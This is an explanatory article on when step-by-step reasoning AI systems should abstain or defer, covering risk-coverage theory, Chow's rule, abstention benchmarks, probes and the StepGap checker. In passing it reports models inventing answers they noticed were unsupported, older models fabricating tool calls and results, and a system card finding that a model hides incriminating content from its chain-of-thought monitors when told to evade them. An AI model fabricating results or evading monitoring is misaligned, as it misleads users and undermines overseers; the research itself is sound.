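# When AI systems that reason in steps should abstain or defer

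## Abstaining and deferring: terms and an example

In artificial intelligence, abstention means giving no final answer to a question and saying so. Deferral means passing the question to a person or another system instead of answering it. Researchers have studied the option of not answering since the 1950s, when the typical case was a machine that recognised printed characters. The problem is harder for many current systems because they work through a question in several steps before they answer.

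A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A search agent runs its own searches while it reasons. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and produces text. In all three, a step is one unit of the written reasoning, such as one inference, or one search with its conclusion. A sub-answer is an intermediate answer that a step produces and later steps rely on. Multi-hop questions require sub-answers because they need two or more facts joined in sequence.

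The system should answer from a body of evidence, such as a text, an image or a set of retrieved documents. A sub-answer is supported if it follows from that evidence, whether or not it is true. One unsupported sub-answer in a chain can leave the final answer unsupported too, though the final answer may read just as confidently. At the end of its reasoning, the system can answer, abstain or defer.

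### The pharmacy door

In an invented example, a patient with poor eyesight photographs a pharmacy door and asks a phone assistant whether she can collect her medicine there at 7 p.m. on Saturday. The assistant runs on a vision-language model and needs three sub-answers: which pharmacy this is, whether the sign on the door gives opening hours, and when the pharmacy closes on Saturday. The pharmacy's name is over the door in large letters. The sign gives opening hours, and the weekday line reads 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., but a poster for flu jabs covers the Saturday line.

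If the assistant abstains, it replies that it cannot tell the Saturday closing time from the photo. A good reply would add that a poster hides the line, so that the patient can lift the poster and try again. If the assistant defers, it sends the question to the pharmacy's staff. If it answers anyway, it will quite likely use the weekday hours and reply that the pharmacy is open until eight. Two of the three sub-answers behind that reply have good support, which makes it hard to notice that the third does not. The patient would also have trouble catching the error. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about real users with visual impairments, who probably cannot check what a system tells them about a picture.

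### Four cases that call for different replies

Because the Saturday line is covered, the question is unanswerable, which here means that the answer exists but is not in the photo. A larger model would do no better with the same photo, but another photo that shows the line would help.

In another version of the example, there is no poster, and the sign has a footnote in small type: Saturday hours are the same as weekday hours, except on the last Saturday of the month, when the pharmacy closes at one. The photo and a calendar are enough to answer the question, but a model may fail to read the footnote or may misapply the exception. A second photo of the same sign might add no information, but a person or a stronger model could find the answer in the photo the patient has already taken.

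*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two sources of trouble data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty means that a question is ambiguous or lacks information needed for a unique answer, which calls for a request for clarification. Model uncertainty means that the question has a unique answer but the model cannot reach it without help, which calls for a tool or a more capable helper. To test whether models can tell the two apart, Ren and colleagues gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. Each model had to either answer or name the kind of uncertainty that stopped it.

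Most models recognised flawed questions much better than their own limits. On questions that demand knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising data uncertainty (a flawed question) and 29.0 for model uncertainty (its own limits). These are F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many of the relevant cases a model catches with how often its label is correct. On mathematical problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, 80.0% against 78.9%, but it scored 0.0 for recognising model uncertainty, against 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches models to expect a solution, so they label the question as flawed when they fail to solve it. The pattern was not uniform, since GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.5 on the same measure.

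They distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by the question alone, so a model's ignorance of a fact it could have looked up counts as model uncertainty, even though the test supplied no documents. For a system that must answer from a photo or a set of files, it is more useful to distinguish them by the evidence supplied, which makes the covered sign a case of data uncertainty.

If the poster were put back and the assistant replied that the pharmacy is open until eight, the reply could be true and still lack support. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such a reply a grounding violation, whether or not it is true. The study tested three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. Of its 1,000 questions, 18 had no answer in the documents, and the study put each of these to each product three times. The product running on Gemini 3 Flash answered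 in 53 of its 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. Ordinary accuracy scoring would count the 33 as successes, but the study penalised them like wrong answers.

Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the three researchers work for the vendor of one of the other products. Still, the remaining two products answered in only 12 and 9 of their 54 trials, a gap too wide to put down to chance. It is more debatable whether a lucky answer deserves the full penalty. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is more lenient about claims checked with the evidence withheld. Because models often answer correctly from memory, it does not count a definite verdict there as a clean error. The patient might agree, since she wants to know when the pharmacy closes and doesn't care where the assistant got the answer. But she cannot tell whether the hours it remembers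 are still correct, and if they changed last spring, she makes a wasted trip.

In the last case, the question rests on a false premise. Suppose the door belongs to an optician. The sign is fully legible and the shop stays open until eight on Saturdays, so a chain of reasoning that began by misidentifying the shop can include two well-supported steps and still end in a useless "yes". The right reply corrects the premise. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly. It counts refuting the question as one form, and classes a reply that declines and then guesses as partial abstention.

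Refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining, because a model may refuse to give instructions for making a poison even when it could state them correctly.

### Predictor, selection function, coverage and risk

The standard formal description separates producing an answer from deciding whether to release it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f takes an input x, here the question together with its evidence, and returns an answer. The selection function g takes the same input and returns 1 if the system should give the answer and 0 if it should withhold it. In the paper's general version, g may also return a probability of answering. Most systems build g from a threshold and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer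 is right. They abstain when the confidence is below the threshold.

Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Write y for the right answer, E for the average over all questions, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions about shop signs, answers 60 and gets 6 of these wrong. Its coverage is 0.6 and its selective risk is 0.1. If it had to answer all 100, it might get 30 wrong, a risk of 0.3 at full coverage. Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, a relationship that El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off.

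A good f does not guarantee a good g. Whitehead and colleagues applied this framework to questions about photos, using the best models of 2022, which answered over 70% of a standard test correctly. When they allowed a selective risk of only 1% and used a model's own output probability as its confidence, coverage fell to 6.8%. They then trained a separate component to predict from the image, question and answer whether the answer was correct, and coverage at the same risk rose to 15.6%. These figures are for old models, but the gap between answering most questions correctly and identifying which answers are correct carries over to newer ones.

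### Chow's rule

Where the threshold should lie depends on how harmful a mistake is. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he worked out the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. Chow's rule, as it is now known, takes a few lines to derive.

Give the system 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

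p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering is worthwhile only if p − L(1 − p) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, and therefore

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, 0.8 when L = 4, and 0.9 when L = 9. For example, when L = 4, a hundred answers, each with a 0.8 chance of being correct, would on average gain 80 points and lose 20 × 4 = 80, for a net score of zero. When L = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy score, the threshold is 0 and guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

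Recent benchmarks apply the rule. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set L at 1 for 6,000 factual questions. Only three of the 36 models they tested in November 2025 scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Do Rosario and colleagues set L at 4 and gave the products no information about it, because they wanted to measure the behaviour that customers get. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, uses the formula in reverse. The examiner picks a threshold t, states it in the prompt, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake (4 points when t = 0.8). The argument for stating t is that a model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty it has no information about.

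Some designers have no price for a mistake. A wasted trip to the pharmacy and a minute of a pharmacist's time do not come in the same unit. They may prefer to fix a maximum selective risk, or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy: answer when the expected loss on that input lies below a cut-off, abstain when it lies above, and if necessary toss a weighted coin at the boundary. Only the position of the cut-off changes. (Setting it from finite data, with a statistical guarantee, is a further problem.)

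The proof assumes that p is known, but in practice p is an estimate. A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system's answers are right, and many systems' confidence is not calibrated. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that if confidence is too high for one class of inputs and too low for another, a single threshold accepts doubtful answers in the first class and rejects sound ones in the second. Changing that threshold may not fix both problems, so they proposed a separate threshold for each class. Their argument does not depend on their experiment, in which they reported better results on remote-sensing images of farmland but set the thresholds on the same test data.

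Abstaining always earns 0, whereas deferring earns whatever the recipient achieves, minus a penalty for asking. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as a special case of deferral, with one expert and a constant penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pharmacist is right 98% of the time, L is 4, and the penalty for the delay is 0.3 points. Deferring is then worth 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 − 0.3 = 0.6. The assistant should answer by itself only if p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0.6, which means p ≥ 0.92. Having a pharmacist to ask therefore raises the threshold for answering from 0.8 to 0.92. While she is available, the assistant has no reason to abstain, because deferring earns more than 0. With several possible recipients, the calculation must also include the choice among them.

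### What one threshold leaves open

The discussion so far treats the answer as a single prediction with a single p. When a system reasons in steps, p combines its confidence in each step, so different failures can produce the same p. Suppose the assistant's confidence in the three pharmacy sub-answers is 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55. If we assume the steps fail independently, we can multiply these to get about 0.50. Three sub-answers at 0.79 each give about 0.49. Under the rule with L = 4, the assistant withholds the answer in both cases. In the first case, somebody should recheck the Saturday line. In the second, no step stands out, and the whole photo may be too blurred to use.

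Checking the steps separately does not solve this if the system then combines the results into one number. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim or question into conditions and compares each one with the evidence using an entailment model. This is a classifier that labels whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another. Each condition's margin is its strongest support minus its strongest contradiction. The overall confidence is the largest absolute margin among the conditions marked as critical. The system answers yes to a yes-or-no question if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none.

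With all three conditions critical, that recipe might assign these margins to a written transcript of the pharmacy photo: 0.95 for the name of the pharmacy, 0.90 for the presence of opening hours, and 0.05 for being open at 7 p.m. on Saturday. The output is yes, with confidence 0.95. That clears the thresholds for L = 4 and even L = 9, because the confidence comes from the best-supported condition, while the answer to the patient's question depends on the least-supported one.

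Abdaljalil and colleagues wrote the lenient rule for biomedical abstracts, where partial evidence can be enough for a yes. In their tests, abstaining on low confidence reduced the error rate. For checking claims, they use a stricter rule that requires support for every critical condition. On the pharmacy transcript, that rule would return "not enough information", again with confidence 0.95. Under both rules, the record of the separate checks marks the Saturday condition as missing its evidence. The selection function never uses that entry, although it is the one the assistant could use to work out that it should ask for a photo without the poster.

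## Why models answer when a step in the reasoning fails

A reasoning model may write in its chain of thought that the question leaves out a needed fact, then give a definite answer anyway. At other times it leaves the gap unmentioned or fills it with an invented detail. The final answers look alike in all these cases, but the fixes differ. A model that overlooks the gap needs better checking, while one that mentions the gap and answers anyway needs a better rule for when to stop.

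### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how models handle questions they should not answer. The researchers, at Meta, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total. The unanswerable questions are of six kinds: they have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern facts that have changed since the model's training, leave the user's intention unclear, or lack a detail needed to answer them. The last kind is called underspecified context. For example, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The covered Saturday line is also an example of underspecified context.

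Sixteen of the datasets cover general topics, from web searches to medical cases, and four cover mathematics and science. For three of those four, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary exam problems, deleted everything before the final question, and kept the intact versions for comparison. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model could get credit for abstaining even when it answered part of the question.

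GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The study's best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues based that average on two pairs of models, comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the reasoning model is a fine-tuned version of the other, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science datasets, where one would expect reasoning models to be strongest. The result shows that such training can reduce abstention, but two pairs, both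 from early 2025, are too few to give a rate for reasoning models in general.

Two further experiments support this. The developers of Tülu 3, an open series of models, released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and from preference data, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards favour a definite answer. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on them had already dropped sharply during training on example replies. In the other experiment, the researchers let s1.1 reason for between 512 and 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it had to answer. With more tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but abstention stayed flat on one of the datasets and got worse on another.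 OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a new system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's question, describing when the model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that fell on answerable questions did not rise significantly. They recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

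### Invented details and endless reasoning

A recall score doesn't measure what a model did when it failed to abstain. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues examined the replies of five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to mathematical problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information or removing the question. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

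Even with that permission, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of 284 unanswerable competition problems and invented an answer to 27.8%. On the remaining 55.3%, it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation. In one example, the problem uses an undefined mathematical operation. The model writes that the problem may lack sufficient information, considers whether the operation is associative, and keeps returning to the same sentence. Invented answers usually come from shorter chains of thought. In a problem about the price of an appliance, the model added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentions and gave a final figure.

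The mix of failures depends on the type of problem. On simpler word problems, the same model abstained 30.7% of the time, invented an answer 53.3% of the time and ran out of tokens only 16.0% of the time. Qwen3-14B, the best of the five, abstained on 54.2% of the competition problems and 82.3% of the word problems. When a model runs out of tokens, the user at least gets no false answer, but gets no explanation either.

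### Doubt in the reasoning and none in the answer

One explanation for the invented answers is that the model notices the gap and answers anyway. To test it, one has to measure noticing separately from abstaining. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, did this in May 2026. A language model read each chain of thought and decided whether it recognised that information was missing. The share of unanswerable questions for which it did is the detection rate. The share on which the final reply abstains is the overall abstention rate. Dividing the two gives the share of detected gaps that led to abstention:

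abstention at detection = overall abstention rate / detection rate

This shortcut works only if the model has detected a missing condition whenever it abstains. Five annotators checked 200 abstaining replies and found that every reply identified the missing condition.

The questions came from a set of problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including MediQ. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the gap in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, so it abstained about 41% of the time when it recognised the gap. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had similar results, recognising the gap in 52.9% of cases and abstaining in 21.1%.

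By the same figures, this explanation accounts for many of the failures, but fewer than half for either model. Out of 100 unanswerable questions, the DeepSeek model failed to abstain on about 81, and it had recognised the gap in about 27 of those. Qwen3 failed to abstain on about 79 and had recognised the gap in about 32. In the remaining failures, the models' reasoning never recognised the gap.

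Gu and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The second was a training method called Judge-Then-Solve, which teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and to stop at once if the verdict is no. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting in line with its verdict and for being right.

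| Model and remedy | Recognised the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| The same, with the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| The same, after Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| The same, with the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
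| The same, after Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The prompt alone roughly tripled abstention in both models and lowered correct answers by about three percentage points. After training, the models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. Qwen3 still abstained on only 72.4% of the unanswerable questions, because it missed the gap in more than a quarter of them. Training hardly changed how often it detected a gap compared with the prompt alone. Both models also abstained on some answerable questions after training. The DeepSeek model answered 92.4% of these questions and Qwen3 94.7%, whereas both had answered all of them before.

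A detection means that the chain of thought contains words a reader would take as recognition of a gap, but reasoning models write such words readily, so it may not show awareness. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the chains of thought as well as the final replies, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also classed more replies to answerable questions as abstentions. The effect was strongest for models such as s1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise themselves. Some of the recognised gaps in the later study may also be habits of style. The models' sharp response to a simple prompt suggests that many are not, since a model has to identify the right questions to abstain on.

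Liu and colleagues tested awareness more actively by interrupting the chain of thought at intermediate points, such as each "wait", and making the model give its final answer there. When interrupted, the models correctly abstained on more than half of the questions on which they had reasoned in circles. They also correctly abstained on a notable share of the questions for which they had invented answers, and this share was higher for larger models.

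An interrupted model might write "I don't know" only because it has not finished the calculation, and that would happen on answerable questions too. A later experiment of theirs gives some evidence of this. When the model wrote "I don't know" at an interruption, it triggered a warning that information might be missing. With these warnings, the share of answerable competition problems that R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved fell from 61.9% to 58.1%, so some of the warnings must have appeared on problems it could have solved.

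Because a bare "I don't know" proves little, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the question was unanswerable. A high percentage of the explanations were correct. But the request reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw once it has been told there is one, not that it would notice the flaw unprompted. Asking for the same explanation on answerable questions would show how often the model invents a flaw when asked for one.

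Liu and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in abstaining by averaging the probabilities that a model gave to the words of its "I don't know" reply. This average was lower for questions that ended in an invented answer or endless reasoning than for those that ended in a correct abstention, and the models gave that reply at fewer of the interruptions. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model recognises the problem but is too unsure to act on it. The results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model has found weaker evidence of a flaw.

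### Signals in the activations

Written reasoning may leave out information that the network has computed. Researchers therefore also look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer's activations x and estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, sampling 1,000 tokens from the reasoning on each problem. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's estimates over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the five models.

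The probes also worked on the simpler word problems, which they had not been trained on. Depending on the model, a probe had a 0.87 to 0.97 chance of ranking a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one. This suggests that the probes had not merely learned quirks of one dataset. However, people made both datasets by altering answerable problems, and such alterations may leave similar traces in both.

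A larger problem is that the probes read activations from the written reasoning. If the model has just written that an operation is undefined, a probe may be detecting that sentence. Its accuracy would then rise as more such sentences accumulate, the pattern Liu and colleagues found. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it when choosing whether to answer or abstain. The probe alone therefore finds a correlate of unanswerability, and calling this awareness would also require evidence that it influences what the model does.

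Liu and colleagues checked the probe's estimate at the end of each passage of reasoning. When the estimate passed a threshold (0.6 for the competition problems), they inserted a warning into the chain of thought that the question might lack information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on anything missing. They also let the model finish early. Abstention on the competition problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any of the five models, and for one it rose slightly.

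Most of the benefit came from the instruction. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept only the early finish, Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens on 10.6% of the competition problems, down from 36.3%, but its invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%. A model whose reasoning is cut short has to answer or abstain, and without a reminder that abstaining is allowed, it often guesses. The intervention makes a good safety device, but because the inserted text tells the model what the probe has found, it is weak evidence that the model already had this information.

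More direct evidence that activations can control abstention comes from Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that distinguishes it from other films of that name. Another asks who wrote a real novel or an invented one, and a third replaces a harmful request with a harmless one. For each type, they averaged the activations over 64 questions that call for abstention and over the 64 counterparts that do not. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the abstention direction r. They then changed the activations while the model was running:

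x′ = x + m · r

In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a positive m made the model abstain more often and a negative m made it abstain less often. Random directions did not have this effect. This establishes a causal link to behaviour, which a probe cannot do.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Adding it also made the model abstain on questions that it should have answered. A direction computed from one type of question changed behaviour on the others, so ambiguous questions and harmful requests seem to share part of the mechanism. The direction looks more like a general tendency to decline than a representation of which fact is missing. A developer who uses it to increase abstention may therefore get more refusals of every sort. Itai and colleagues worked mainly with one small model and with short questions. Their results do not show that steering changes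 the same signal that Liu and colleagues read from longer reasoning.

### Answering a different question

A model may also fail to abstain because it has drifted to a question that does have an answer. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, build a method on this idea, called trace inversion:

1. The model writes its chain of thought for the user's question q.
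2. A language model sees only this chain of thought and reconstructs the question q* that it most probably answers.
3. Three checks compare q with q*, and the system abstains if most of them find a mismatch.

One check measures how close the two questions are in a numerical representation of their meaning. A second uses a language model to compare their intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a model that detects unsupported text, to test whether q* is grounded in q.

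In one test item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer. The method used gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to reconstruct the question the model had answered, and the result was who was more *likely* to be uncomfortable. A stereotype about old people is enough to answer that question. The numerical comparison didn't detect this small change in wording, but Granite Guardian did.

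Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as correct if the system abstained when its answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been right. With trace inversion, between 70.2% and 76.2% of decisions were correct, depending on the model. The other methods tested included confidence scores and criticism by other models, and the best of them on each model scored between 51.9% and 64.8%. Trace inversion scored highest in 33 of the 36 model-dataset pairs.

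The experiment shows that a mismatch between q and q* predicts when to abstain, but it does not measure awareness or identify the cause of the error. A model would also produce a chain of thought about an altered question if it noticed the missing detail and decided to assume a value, or if it misread the question at the start. Six of the nine datasets contain only answerable questions, on which the method has to catch ordinary mistakes as well as unsupported assumptions.

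Trace inversion has a further limit in systems that reason in steps, because it is better suited to finding a changed question than a gap in the evidence for one step. Suppose the pharmacy assistant reads the weekday hours and concludes that the shop is open at 7 p.m. on Saturday. The question reconstructed from its chain of thought might be about weekday hours, which would expose the error. But it might equally be the patient's own question, because the chain of thought mentions Saturday and reaches a conclusion about it. The two questions would then match, and the unsupported sub-answer would pass.

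### Models released in 2026

The AbstentionBench scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models seem to handle some forms of missing information better, though the tests differ too much to compare the scores directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the testing report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of replies when a prompt referred to an absent attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. When a prompt called for a capability the model lacked, such as access to a database, it did so in 84.8% of replies, up from 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Older models had often written out a tool call and its result as though the tool had run. In a search agent, a fabricated result like that would be an unsupported sub-answer on which every later step depends.

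A missing attachment is probably easier to notice than a missing premise in an otherwise complete problem. The improvement on false premises was smaller, from 76.0% for Opus 4.6 to 80.0% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which is a broader claim than one about missing information.

Tests from outside these companies are less encouraging. Gu and colleagues compared closed and open models and found that they abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of questions with missing information. Do Rosario and colleagues found that the Gemini 3 Flash product they tested almost never abstained when the documents didn't contain an answer. Both results are from 2026, but neither covers the models released this autumn.

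OpenAI's announcement of one of those models, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a different policy. It says Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This is reasonable for long tasks, where stopping at every small omission would be tiresome, but it depends on judging correctly which gaps are routine. Reading the Saturday hours off the weekday line might well look like a sensible assumption, yet the patient would arrive to find the place closed.

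Astra also makes awareness harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and they do not concern missing premises. Still, a detection rate depends on models writing down what they notice. Probes do not rely on what a model writes, but they require access to its activations, which outside researchers normally lack for closed models.

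## Checking each step against text evidence

A checker receives the question, the evidence and one step of the written reasoning, and judges whether the evidence supports that step's sub-answer. It doesn't need the model's own account of its doubts or access to its activations. If the evidence doesn't support the sub-answer, the system can search again, correct the step, abstain or defer before later steps build on that sub-answer.

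The simplest checker is an entailment model that compares the evidence with the sub-answer. But a page about a different person with the same name can mislead it, and it cannot tell whether the step was looking for the right thing. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, May 2026) therefore adds three judgments by a language model before the entailment model. Its checker is designed for search agents that answer multi-hop questions.

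### The five stages of StepGap

The evidence for a step is everything the agent has retrieved so far. If that evidence does not entail the sub-answer, the step has a gap. StepGap sorts gaps into three types and ties each to a repair:

- A contradicted claim conflicts with the evidence, and the agent should retract it.
- Irrelevant evidence does not concern the entity or relation that the step needs, and the agent should search again with a different query.
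- A missing bridge means that the documents are about the right subject but do not establish the sub-answer. The agent should search for the missing link.

The checker works through five stages and stops at the first gap it finds. GPT-4.1-mini handles stages A to C in a single call, and a small entailment model handles D and E.

| Stage | What it checks | Label if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | The step is about the right entity and relation | Contradicted claim |
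| B | A conclusion of "cannot be determined" is justified | Contradicted claim |
| C | The documents are about the right entity; if so, find a quote | Irrelevant evidence |
| D | The quote entails the sub-answer | Missing bridge if the quote leaves it open, contradicted claim if it conflicts |
| E | For a final answer without a quote, an earlier document entails it | Irrelevant evidence |

Stage A comes before checking the documents because a search for the wrong thing cannot return the evidence needed. If the question is about the author of a book and the step looks for the director of the film, the step fails Stage A. The label "contradicted claim" fits this failure only loosely, since no document contradicts anything. It fits better in Stage B, where the agent says the answer cannot be determined but the documents contain it. A justified "cannot be determined" passes without a gap.

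The quote in Stage C must be a word-for-word passage of 5 to 20 words. In Stage D, the entailment model receives only this quote and the sub-answer, so the language model's earlier judgments cannot influence it. Because this check depends on quoted text, checking sub-answers against images requires other methods.

### A two-hop question, step by step

Suppose an agent has to find the country where the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy was born. (The pharmacy and its founder are invented.) It first retrieves a local history page and concludes that Clara Voss founded the pharmacy. This step has the right pharmacy and relation, so it passes Stage A, and Stage B does not apply. In Stage C, the language model confirms that the page is about Ashdown Pharmacy and copies the sentence "Ashdown Pharmacy was founded in 1931 by Clara Voss". The quote entails the sub-answer, so there is no gap.

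In the next step, the agent retrieves a short biography and concludes that Voss was born in Austria. The best available quote is "Voss studied in Vienna before she moved to Leeds in 1929". The quote is about the right person, but she could have come from another country to study in Vienna. The entailment model classifies the quote as neither supporting nor contradicting the sub-answer, and StepGap reports a missing bridge. The agent should now search for her birthplace.

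The same step would get different labels with different documents. A biography of a painter also called Clara Voss would fail Stage C as irrelevant evidence. If a biography of the right Clara Voss gave her birthplace as Budapest, Stage D would mark the claim as contradicted.

Suppose instead that the agent ignores the warning and answers "Austria". If Stage C finds no quote for this answer, Stage E compares it with each earlier document about Voss. None of them entails it, so the label is "irrelevant evidence". The same missing fact has received two different labels, though both lead to another search.

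This procedure can miss unsupported claims in search steps. When Stage C finds no quote for a search step, StepGap passes the step as having no gap. Ji and colleagues chose this because a search query is not a statement that an entailment model can test, but a search step can also contain a sub-answer. If the biography had no passage about Voss's origins, "born in Austria" would still pass in the second step. StepGap could catch it only once it had become the final answer, and a system designed to stop early would benefit from an earlier warning.

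### What a score of 72.0 means

To test the checker, Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answer 82 multi-hop questions using search. Two annotators labelled the 181 steps, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on whether a step had a gap with a Cohen's kappa of 0.704, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For missing bridges, of which there were only nine, kappa was 0.43.

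StepGap reached a step-level F1 of 72.0. A version that used GPT-4.1-mini at every stage scored 70.1, which is well within the error bars. The published precision and recall show what these scores count. They fit a set with 104 true gaps, and each checker flagged 107 steps. StepGap was right about 76 of its flags and the other version about 74 of its own, so the difference comes down to two steps. F1 here is computed for the class "gap":

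F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flags + true gaps) = 2 × 76 / (107 + 104) = 0.72

A checker that flagged all 181 steps without reading them would be right 104 times and would score 2 × 104 / (181 + 104) = 0.73. At the paper's stated gap rate of 59%, which is slightly higher than these counts imply, it would score 0.74. StepGap scores slightly lower than this checker.

StepGap wrongly flagged 31 of the 77 sound steps and missed 28 of the 104 gaps. By these counts, it classified 67% of the steps correctly, while flagging every step would get 57%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on steps with and without gaps, is 60.6% according to the paper, but the counts imply about 66%. Flagging every step would score 50%. StepGap therefore does better than flagging everything on measures that also give credit for leaving sound steps alone, so its flags carry some information.

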